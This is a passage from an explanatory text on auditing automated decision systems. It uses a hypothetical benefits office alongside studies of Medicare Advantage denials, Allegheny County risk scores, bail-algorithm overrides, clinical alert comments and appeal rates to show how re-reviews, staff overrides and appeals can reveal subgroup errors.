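This estimate is uncertain because it depends on which files were drawn. The standard error of the 30 per cent is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Because the office has read 100 of only 360 files, a correction factor of √(260 / 359) reduces the standard error to 3.9 points. The appealed cases add no sampling error, so the standard error for the whole group is 3.9 × 360/400, or 3.5 points. The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or 7 points, which puts the error rate between 28 and 42 per cent.

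Most of this precision comes from the random draw. If a manager had picked the 100 files, the office would know of 62 wrong refusals and 78 right ones, but could not generalise to the other 260. The worst-case bounds would then be 15.5 and 80.5 per cent.

To find out whether platform workers fare worse than others, the office needs a second sample. Suppose it draws 100 of the other applicants' 17,640 unappealed refusals, and 10 prove wrong. With the 968 refusals overturned on appeal included, the estimate for these applicants is about 14 per cent. The difference between the groups is 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. The office has to draw the two samples separately, because 100 files drawn from all 18,000 unappealed refusals would include only about 2 platform workers.

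If reading files is expensive, the office may prefer to start with the most informative ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which concerns the risk of extreme losses, ranks possible new outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. But the average of files picked this way no longer represents the rest.

Reviewers who receive only refusals know what the office decided in every case. To hide its decisions, the office can mix in some of its 600 approvals, which also lets it estimate how many approvals were wrong. If the reviewers find that all of those approvals were right, then about 740 of the 1,000 platform workers qualified and the office refused 140 of them, or 19 per cent. The 35 per cent figure describes the same errors as a share of refusals.

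The reviewers also need to know whether to judge a decision by the file or by the facts. Refusing the courier was correct given the file the model received, which showed an income of €2,643, but wrong on the facts. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that a well-structured decision can score badly against outcomes generated under different information. A caseworker's annual appraisal should probably rest on what the caseworker could see, but a search for people the system misjudges should rest on whether they qualified when they applied, with a separate note of whether the file contained enough to show it.

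### A re-review of Medicare denials

The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audits the department's programmes, including Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people. Many members get their cover through Medicare Advantage, in which Medicare pays private insurers a fixed sum per member, so the insurers may gain by refusing care. They often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will cover it.

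The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. It covered insurers' decisions in general, not those of a particular model. Investigators randomly sampled 250 denied requests, 247 of which were eligible. They sampled insurers with few denials more heavily, taking 50 cases from the two with the most denials and 120 from the nine with the fewest. Each case therefore represented about 104 denials in the first group and about 21 in the second, and the investigators weighted the results accordingly.

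Specialists in medical coding checked each case against the rules the insurer cited. If the answer depended on medical need, a physician read the records. If the physician thought the treatment was necessary or wanted a second opinion, they took the case to a panel of three, which had to reach a consensus. A coding specialist then checked that the request also met Medicare's administrative rules.

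The Office of Inspector General estimated that 13.3 per cent of the denied requests (95 per cent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 per cent) met Medicare's coverage rules, or 1,631 of the 12,273 eligible denials that week. Insurers had reversed only some of these within three months, amounting to 2.8 per cent of all denials. A log of reversals would have included about a fifth of the errors that the re-review found.

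The insurers disputed the impression this gave. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) quotes their trade association, AHIP, which pointed out that insurers had approved 95 per cent of prior authorisation requests in 2018. If 5 per cent of requests are denied and 13 per cent of those denials are wrong, roughly 7 in every 1,000 requests are wrongly denied. Both error rates are legitimate, but the rate across all requests can be low even when the rate is high for a subgroup that receives most of the denials.

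It was also unclear what counted as an error. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first, which Medicare's own rules do not require. The agency that runs Medicare told the investigators that insurers could add criteria that did not contradict those rules, but its guidance was too vague to establish whether the X-ray requirement did. The 13 per cent is therefore the share of denials that Medicare itself would probably have approved, which may be higher than the share that broke the rules for insurers. WTOP, a Washington news station, reported in 2026 that the agency had later issued a rule clarifying that insurers may not be more restrictive than original Medicare.

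The study was not blind, since every case was a denial and the coding specialists read the insurer's reasons. One physician could settle a case by finding the treatment unnecessary, but a finding that it was necessary required a panel's agreement. This put fewer checks on overly strict reviewers than on overgenerous ones, so the estimate may be somewhat low.

The sample contained 33 wrong denials and was too small to show much about subgroups. The investigators concluded that they could not generalize the causes or the types of treatment involved to all denials.

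### When reviewers disagree

A re-review is also a judgement and can be wrong. The Medicare investigators acknowledged that their results depended on the reviewers' interpretations and clinical judgement. They had a coding specialist do independent second reviews of some cases, but their account of the method gives no rate of agreement.

The benefits office can measure disagreement by giving the same 100 files to two reviewers who do not see each other's answers. Suppose the results are as follows:

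| | Second reviewer: refusal wrong | Second reviewer: refusal right |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: refusal wrong | 24 | 6 |
| First reviewer: refusal right | 8 | 62 |

The reviewers agree on 86 files, but some of that agreement could be luck. Two people who marked 30 and 32 files as wrong at random would agree on about 57. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (86 − 57) / (100 − 57), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

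The estimated error rate depends on how the 14 disputed refusals are counted. If all 14 were right, 24 of the 100 were wrong and the error rate among the 400 refusals is 30 per cent. If all 14 were wrong, it is 42 per cent. In this example, disagreement between reviewers adds about as much uncertainty as the random sampling of files. A third reviewer can settle the disputed cases, but the office should still publish the range.

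Reviewers' mistakes inflate the measured error rate most when real errors are rare. A reviewer who misjudges one file in ten, in either direction, would report an error rate of 30 per cent if 25 per cent of refusals were truly wrong, and 10 per cent if none were. Comparisons between groups are more reliable. If mistakes were equally common in both groups, the same reviewer would report a true difference of 20 points as 16, and would not report a difference where there was none. But mistakes may be more common for platform workers, whose irregular pay makes their files harder to judge.

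Double review cannot detect a mistake that both reviewers share. If the case file shows only the courier's converted monthly income of €2,643, two careful reviewers will agree that the office was right to refuse her. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that biases of this kind cannot be observed from such data alone, and that uncovering them may require a dedicated study. For the benefits office, the study could be as simple as asking a few dozen of the sampled applicants for their payslips.

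## What staff overrides show

A re-review is slow and covers only the files in its sample. The decision log already records every case in which staff disagreed with the model, and an analyst can count those cases by subgroup in an afternoon. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes this kind of monitoring. It argues that if experts contest a system's outputs unusually often in one category of case, those outputs differ systematically from expert judgment, and the institution should review that category. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treat each override by a doctor or nurse as an expert judgment that another action was better for that patient. They work for a health company and have not yet published tests of their framework.

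Suppose the benefits office's model recommended refusing 450 platform workers and staff approved 50 of them, which leaves the 400 refusals in the log. The model also recommended refusing 20,000 other applicants, and staff approved 400 of them. Staff overrode no approvals. The override rate for recommended refusals is 11 per cent for platform workers and 2 per cent for everyone else.

This gap shows that the model misjudges platform workers only if several other things are true. Staff must know something about these applicants that the model does not, and they must be free to act on it. They must also be reacting to the case itself, not to their workload or an office policy, and they must be right more often than the model. The following formula shows why this matters:

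override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f,

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that staff override, and f is the share of correct ones that they override. The log gives only the left-hand side. A high rate can mean that the model is often wrong, that staff are good at noticing when it is, or that staff often reject good advice.

The re-review estimated that 35 per cent of the refusals staff let stand were wrong for platform workers, compared with about 14 per cent for others. If every override was right, the model made 190 wrong recommendations among the 450 for platform workers, or 42 per cent, and staff caught 26 per cent of them. For others, the model was wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and staff caught 13 per cent of the errors. The model's error rate is less than three times as high for platform workers, but the override rate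 is more than five times as high because staff also caught a larger share of the errors.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that turns county records on a family into a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the risk that someone will report the child again or that the county will remove the child from home. When the removal score is 18 or higher, the screen marks the case as mandatory, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

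For a time, the software that fetched families' records wrongly returned zeros for some records, so some scores were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the call workers had done. They excluded calls that the county had to investigate by law and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals, the county's term for these reports. Most of the scores the workers saw had been right or nearly right.

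| Cases, by what the call worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown any other score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

If call workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated the cases in the last two rows at the same rate. Among cases that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score on screen was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, which made a clear difference only at the top of the scale.

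Their extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among the families staff investigated after seeing a score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Nobody knows how many of the families staff did not investigate needed help, which is the selective labels problem again.

The call workers made some use of the model. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after its introduction, but the investigation rate for cases that met the mandatory standard rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

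An override is still weak evidence about any one case. Call workers rejected 34 per cent of all mandatory flags and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, so a rejected flag was only about 1.3 times as likely to be wrong as a flag picked at random. If one in ten of all flags had been wrong, about one in eight of the rejected flags would have been wrong.

Staff in Allegheny County were also well placed to catch errors. Call workers heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's data system. They had learned the job before the county introduced the model, so they knew how to read those records without a score. The courier's caseworker might have neither advantage if the case system shows only the courier's converted income and the caseworker joined after the office introduced the model.

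De-Arteaga and colleagues also knew about the fault before they looked at the overrides. They showed that staff departed from the scores more often when the scores were wrong, but not that an analyst could have discovered the fault by counting departures. The call workers apparently did not identify it. The researchers suggest that the workers might have done so if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, but might equally have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records.

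### Few overrides can be a bad sign

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation even when available information would show that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system did not flag a problem, and to errors of commission, when they act on bad advice. A caseworker who has the courier's four payslips on file but refuses her because the model recommended it makes an error of commission.

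Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks with an answer that people could in principle check, such as diagnosing a patient, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what someone will do. Whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit can also be checked in principle, so automation bias is probably the greater danger for the office. Time pressure and complicated tasks can make it worse, and a file with irregular pay takes longer to check than one with a monthly salary. Staff may therefore rely on the model most for applicants with irregular pay, the group missing from its training data.

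A low override rate is poor evidence that a model serves a group well. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations, and point out that her agreement with any one of them carries almost no information.

Staff may also have reasons to follow advice they doubt. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, an account of the research for the bank, McKay (2025) stresses that judges' decisions changed even where the predictions had not. Albright attributes the change to recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who releases someone against advice takes the blame alone. A benefits caseworker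 who has to justify overriding a recommendation, but not agreeing with one, has a similar incentive.

### Overrides with other causes

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types according to what caused the disagreement. Their examples are medical, but the types fit the benefits office too:

| Type | Example at the benefits office | What it suggests about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The applicant has told the caseworker that she lost her job last week | It lacks a fact |
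| Judgement | The caseworker has the same facts as the model and reads them differently | It may weigh the facts badly |
| Workflow | There is no time to check a document, so the caseworker approves the claim for now | Nothing |
| Protocol | A standing rule tells staff to approve everyone in emergency housing | It does not include the rule |
| Capability | A new caseworker is unsure how to process a refusal and approves instead | Nothing |

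The log does not record the type of override, so an analyst has to infer it. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary care doctors decline to start a recommended heart drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that learned from the raw count would treat the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it, even though what the doctors needed was support.

Such causes can be common with hospital alerts. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46 to 96 per cent of medication alerts, depending on the study. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) explains that frequent, low-quality alerts tire staff, who may then dismiss useful ones too. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 650 of those cases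 they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In most overrides, then, users were postponing the decision and had not said that the alert was wrong.

Sometimes an alert goes to the wrong person, and an override then reflects who saw it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert that should prompt staff to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital but also appears when an outpatient clinician opens the record.

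A difference between caseworkers can look like a difference between subgroups. Suppose one caseworker overrides 20 per cent of recommended refusals, whoever the applicant is, while her colleagues override 2 per cent. If she handles half of the platform workers' files and few other files, the platform workers' override rate will be 11 per cent, the same as in the log, even if the model works as well for them as for other applicants. Comparing platform workers with other applicants whose files the same caseworker handled in the same month would remove this effect.

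Overrides can reflect staff prejudice as well as model errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research on bail in Kentucky that found judges overrode low- and moderate-risk recommendations more often for black defendants than for white ones. An analyst who took those overrides as proof of the model's errors would conclude that it underestimated black defendants' risk. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that call workers' willingness to follow the mandatory standard varied with the poverty of a family's neighbourhood.

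### Whether overrides improve decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They rejected 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

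Some of these overrides had nothing to do with the algorithm's accuracy. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did will reject many recommendations to detain, even if she agrees with its ranking of defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, counting the released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Their approach builds on contraction. They estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolation, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York.

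At the same release rate, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and education levels, so the judges did not appear to be compensating for a weakness of the algorithm in one of those groups.

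The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Both groups overrode it about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants, so override rates could not have identified the better judges. The two groups seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use them to decide whose overrides to trust.

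Overrides at the benefits office may also reflect disagreement with the threshold rather than the ranking. A caseworker who thinks the threshold should be 0.40 rather than 0.50 will override every refusal with a score between the two. If many platform workers score in that range, their override rate will be high even though the caseworker does not dispute their scores. Overrides of much lower scores, such as the courier's 0.31, are better evidence of disagreement about the case.

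Override rates can also change while the quality of decisions stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same economists found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

Child protection again provides a more encouraging result. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a risk score, which they were free to disregard. Children in that group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated the same overall share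 of families in each group. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. That estimate is less certain than the trial result, because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide for a third group.

The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. One explanation from Grimon and Mills is that the score predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care, while the social workers also considered whether another investigation would help. A team may therefore be right to leave a high-scoring family alone even if the score is accurate. Overrides are clearer evidence of a wrong score at the benefits office, where the score and the decision concern the same question.

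*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, concludes that the scores have had modest effects at most and that evidence is limited on when overrides improve or worsen decisions. It notes that a judge can see relevant facts that are missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, but can also be influenced by irrelevant things such as fatigue. An override rate combines the effects of both kinds of influence.

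### What staff write when they override

Written reasons for overrides can distinguish causes that the override rate combines. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested this at Partners HealthCare in Boston, where clinicians could type a comment when they overrode an alert. The alerts came from fixed rules, such as one that warns the doctor if a patient on a certain drug has low potassium. Over nearly two years, 282 rules triggered alerts, and 120 of them received at least 10 comments. One researcher read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic, and a second reviewed the conclusions.

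Sixty-two of the 120 rules investigated were broken, meaning that at least one alert had gone off contrary to the rule's stated logic. Another 13 did not account for an important fact in the patient's chart. Together these made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use, and the true share may be higher because nobody investigated rules with few comments.

Several of the faults affected a definable subgroup of patients. One rule recommended a beta blocker for people with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It did not recognise carvedilol, which the drug database listed in a separate class, so doctors kept receiving the alert for patients taking it. "He is on beta blocker!" one wrote. Another rule called for blood tests for everyone taking ciclosporin, including people who used it only as eye drops and did not need the tests. In both cases, staff named the feature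 the rule had missed in their comments.

Aaron and colleagues also tried to find the faulty rules without reading every comment. When they ranked the rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty or in need of improvement, compared with about 12 expected from a random order. They then used a list of words and punctuation to rank the rules by the share of comments containing angry or exasperated language, and 16 of the top 20 had a problem. A classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17, which the hospital group did not consider worth the extra work. The group decided to have staff read all the comments every day, with the angry or exasperated ones highlighted.

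The benefits office could use the same approach to find a group that its log has no field for. If caseworkers explain several of the 50 overrides with phrases such as "delivery app, pay changes every week", an analyst has a description of the subgroup and a likely cause. But the cause may be harder to confirm than in Boston, because a trained model, unlike a fixed rule, has no stated logic that a reviewer can compare with what happened.

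Many logs contain no useful comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined millions of overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of them, and the most common choice on the menu, "physician approved override", did not explain why the alert was overridden. Staff typed a comment for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, and 68 per cent of those comments were meaningless characters, such as a single repeated letter.

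### Testing whether staff add information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of whether staff know something that the recorded features do not contain. It needs the features, the staff's decision and the true outcome for each case, and works as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two staff decisions, and count the errors in the resulting data.
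3. Repeat this many times, say 1,000.
4. See how often the shuffled decisions contain as few errors as the real ones.

If staff rely only on the recorded features, they can't tell the two cases in a pair apart, so swapping their decisions should improve results as often as it worsens them. If the real decisions almost always give better results than the swapped ones, staff must be using information outside those features.

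Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whom to admit, and a standard score based on nine features predicts who will need hospital care. The doctors' decisions were correct for 55 per cent of patients, and they admitted 99 per cent of those who needed care. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 per cent of patients and included 98 per cent of those who needed care.

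The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the two patients' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had no information beyond those features, a swap would be equally likely to add or remove errors in each of the 44 pairs where it mattered, and the chance of it adding errors in 42 or more would be less than one in a billion.

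People can therefore be less accurate than a score and still use relevant information that it lacks. The doctors admitted too many patients overall, which lowered their accuracy, but they usually had a good reason when they treated two apparently identical patients differently. One patient might have been taking blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and are not part of the score. Angelova and colleagues measured whether overrides improved decisions overall. Judges whose overrides did not improve decisions by that measure could still have been using relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

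The benefits office could run a version of this for platform workers. It would match each of the 50 people whose refusal staff overrode with one of the 400 they refused, using the model's inputs, and then send all 100 files for re-review. Suppose the reviewers find that 30 of the 50 overridden applicants qualified, compared with 18 of the 50 others. In 20 of the pairs only one person qualified, and in 16 of those it was the person staff had approved. If the caseworkers had been guessing, a result of 16 or more out of 20 would occur about 6 times in 1,000. The office could then read those 16 files to find out what the caseworkers had noticed.

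The matching is easiest with a few simple features. With dozens, hardly any two applicants are alike, and Alur and colleagues recommend other statistical tests then. They also warn that their method does not account for decisions that change the outcome. This is a smaller problem for the benefits office if the reviewers judge whether each person qualified on the day they applied.

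## What appeals show

An override records what a staff member thought of a recommendation, while an appeal comes from the applicant, who may know facts that the caseworker didn't and that were missing from the model's inputs. The courier knew that she did not earn €610 every week, and her appeal corrected an income figure that her caseworker had left unchanged.

An appeal also ends in a ruling, which makes it easy to mistake the overturn rate for an error rate. At the benefits office, 80 per cent of platform workers' appeals succeed, compared with 49 per cent of other applicants' appeals. But only one refused applicant in ten appeals. The re-review gives an estimate for all refusals, and the two can be set side by side if every appeal reached the right result:

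| | Platform workers | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 400 | 19,600 |
| Wrong refusals (estimate) | 140 | 2,732 |
| Error rate among refusals | 35% | 14% |
| Share of wrong refusals that led to an appeal | 23% | 35% |
| Share of correct refusals that led to an appeal | 3% | 6% |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 49% |

In both groups, people the office wrongly refused were far more likely to appeal than people it rightly refused, so the overturn rate is much higher than the error rate. The overturn rate also understates the difference between the groups, because wrongly refused platform workers appealed less often than other wrongly refused applicants. Platform workers' overturn rate is 1.6 times that of other applicants, but their error rate is 2.5 times as high.

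The overturn rate can also make errors look more common than they are. Suppose the office refuses 400 people in each of two towns and is wrong about 80 of them in each. In the first town everyone appeals, and the overturn rate is 20 per cent. In the second, an advice centre turns away weak cases, so only 40 people appeal and 36 win. The overturn rate there is 90 per cent, even though the office is equally accurate in both towns.

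### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The gap between the two rates can be just as wide in practice. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed in 2019. The HHS Office of Inspector General re-reviewed denials from one week of that year and found that about 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. The two figures are compatible because patients and doctors appealed only 7.5 per cent of denials.

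In June 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) published two reports on care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. Its companion, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers inpatient rehabilitation, for instance after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions. Both use data for June 2024 from 19 insurers. These insurers had about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

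KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the main rates together. The last two columns of this table come from multiplying them:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal | Requests denied, then reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 2% |
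| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 7% |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 8% |

For skilled nursing, 18 per cent of denials led to an appeal and 95 per cent of those appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed about 17 per cent of all skilled-nursing denials. Appeals succeeded 2.6 times as often for skilled nursing as for long-term hospitals, but the share of denials that insurers reversed was only 1.3 times as high. As a share of all requests, reversals were more common for long-term hospitals, because insurers denied so few requests for skilled nursing.

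None of these columns shows the error rate. If every appeal reached the right result, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent for skilled nursing and from 13 to 77 per cent for long-term hospitals. HHS OIG rightly concludes from the 95 per cent figure only that some patients were initially denied necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern.

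The figures cover insurers' decisions in general, and it is not known whether a model played any part in these denials. They are useful here as evidence about appeal statistics, but they don't measure any decision model's accuracy.

### When an organisation gives way

KFF offers two explanations for the 95 per cent. Insurers may routinely deny skilled nursing care that they ought to approve. Or they may expect few appeals and prefer to reverse a denial rather than defend it before an independent body at the next stage, where losing hurts the plan's star rating, a public measure of quality. In that case, an insurer might reverse even a denial it could have justified.

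Insurers' fear of the independent body cannot fully explain the gap between types of care, because under Medicare Advantage, every denial that an insurer upholds goes to that body. The cost of approving the care may also matter. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay, and the overturn rates fall as the cost rises. But three types of care are too few to establish a pattern, and doctors may also disagree more often about who needs the expensive types.

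Overturn rates also differ between insurers. For inpatient rehabilitation, HHS OIG found that they ranged from 14 to 86 per cent. An analyst comparing subgroups therefore needs to know which organisation decided each case. One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the skilled-nursing requests, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. If a subgroup's requests go mostly to one contractor, its overturn rate may reflect how that contractor decides cases.

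According to the same report on skilled nursing, insurers and their contractors denied 40 per cent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 per cent of requests from everyone else. That gap would justify re-reviewing a sample of residents' cases, but it does not show that the insurers misjudge residents, who may qualify less often for care beyond what the home provides.

### Why the appeal succeeded

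An analyst can learn more from a reversal when the log gives the grounds. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says that appeals often succeed because someone sends a document that was missing from the first request, as Connole reports in the trade press. In a Bloomberg News article in the Los Angeles Times, an executive at a large Illinois medical practice says that about 60 per cent of its successful appeals concerned denials with an administrative cause, such as missing records or confusion about the insurer's requirements. The rest involved clinical discussions. This is one practice's account of its own cases, but it suggests that administrative denials can make up a large share of those reversed.

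"Document missing" is also the organisation's version of events. In its earlier re-review, HHS OIG found cases where the insurer said a request lacked documentation, although the records already in the file were enough to support it. The benefits office could check for this if its log included the date each document arrived.

Suppose that, of the 32 successful appeals by platform workers, 24 corrected a monthly income that the software had converted from weekly pay, 5 brought a new document and 3 ended when the office conceded without giving a reason. Among the 1,960 appeals by other applicants, 20 corrected a converted income. The conversion was at fault in 60 per cent of platform workers' appeals and 1 per cent of everyone else's. This is much stronger evidence than the two overturn rates, because it identifies a specific error that the office can test for in other cases.

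### Comparing one year with another

KFF's Medicare Advantage overturn rates for 2024 and 2025 come from different data, so the drop between them is not a trend. Its analysis of 2024 put the rate at 80.7 per cent, using the numbers that insurers report to the government and counting partial as well as full reversals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 67 per cent for 2025, but this figure covers only the six largest insurers and only standard requests, not urgent ones. Those insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted the percentages by enrolment.

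Weighting alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 100 appeals and reverses 40 denials, and the other receives 900 and reverses 810. Together they reverse 850 of 1,000, or 85 per cent, but the average of their reversal rates (40 and 90 per cent), weighted by enrolment, is 65 per cent. Among real insurers, patients appealed 1.6 per cent of denials at Kaiser and 19.9 per cent at CVS Health in 2024, according to KFF.

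HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* reported that insurers overturned 75 per cent of appealed denials in 2014–16, but this included refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. The Center for Medicare Advocacy quotes the same report as finding that patients and providers appealed only 1 per cent of denials. Insurers therefore reversed fewer than one denial in a hundred at that stage, though this still amounted to about 216,000 a year.

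Even with consistent data, a change in the overturn rate is hard to interpret. If the benefits office repaired its income conversion, the 24 successful appeals about it would disappear, and the platform workers' overturn rate would fall from 80 per cent to 50 per cent (8 of 16). The rate would fall by the same amount if the office left the conversion unrepaired and discouraged those 24 people from appealing.

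### Comparing shares of appeals

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for databases in which people report harm from a particular system, such as side effects of a vaccine or unfair treatment by a lender. These databases contain nothing about people who did not report. The method compares a subgroup's share of the reports with its share of the population that uses the system. An organisation can treat appeals as the reports and use the method without overturn rates.

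A large share of reports could mean that a subgroup suffers more harm, or that its members report more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. Mistaken reports count too, so the ratio can be above 1. Their Proposition 3.2 makes two assumptions:

- The subgroup's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population.
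- Its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the ratio for the whole population.

The subgroup's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the rate for the whole population, is then at least β / b.

By Bayes' rule, the subgroup's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its reporting rate divided by the overall reporting rate. If this ratio is β, and readiness to report accounts for a factor of at most b, then harm must account for a factor of at least β / b. In the example from Dai and colleagues, b is 1.25 and β is 1.75, so the subgroup suffers harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the population overall.

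At the benefits office, platform workers submit 1 per cent of applications and 2 per cent of appeals, so β is 2. If they appeal no more readily than other people, so that b is 1, the office wrongly refuses them at least twice as often as applicants in general. By the re-review estimate, the office wrongly refuses 14 per cent of platform workers who apply and 2.9 per cent of all applicants, a much higher relative risk of 4.9. The method underestimates the risk because platform workers lodge only 0.29 appeals per wrong refusal, compared with 0.70 for all applicants.

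The choice of population matters just as much. If the office compares appeals with refusals rather than with applications, platform workers account for 2 per cent of both. The ratio is then 1, so the method doesn't flag them, although 35 per cent of their refusals are wrong. An analyst who wants to use refusals as the comparison could count only successful appeals. Platform workers have 3.2 per cent of those, which gives a ratio of 1.6, but this brings back the question of why the organisation gave way.

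An analyst cannot determine b from reports alone, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that estimating reporting rates is a separate research problem. But the analyst can calculate how large b would have to be to explain the result without extra harm. A ratio of 2, for example, would be evidence of extra harm unless platform workers lodged at least twice as many appeals per wrong refusal as applicants in general.

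### Testing after every appeal

An organisation would rather find a problem early than wait for its annual figures. But an ordinary significance test is designed to be used once on a set of data. If an analyst repeats a test at the 5 per cent level after every appeal, the chance of at least one false alarm soon rises well above 5 per cent.

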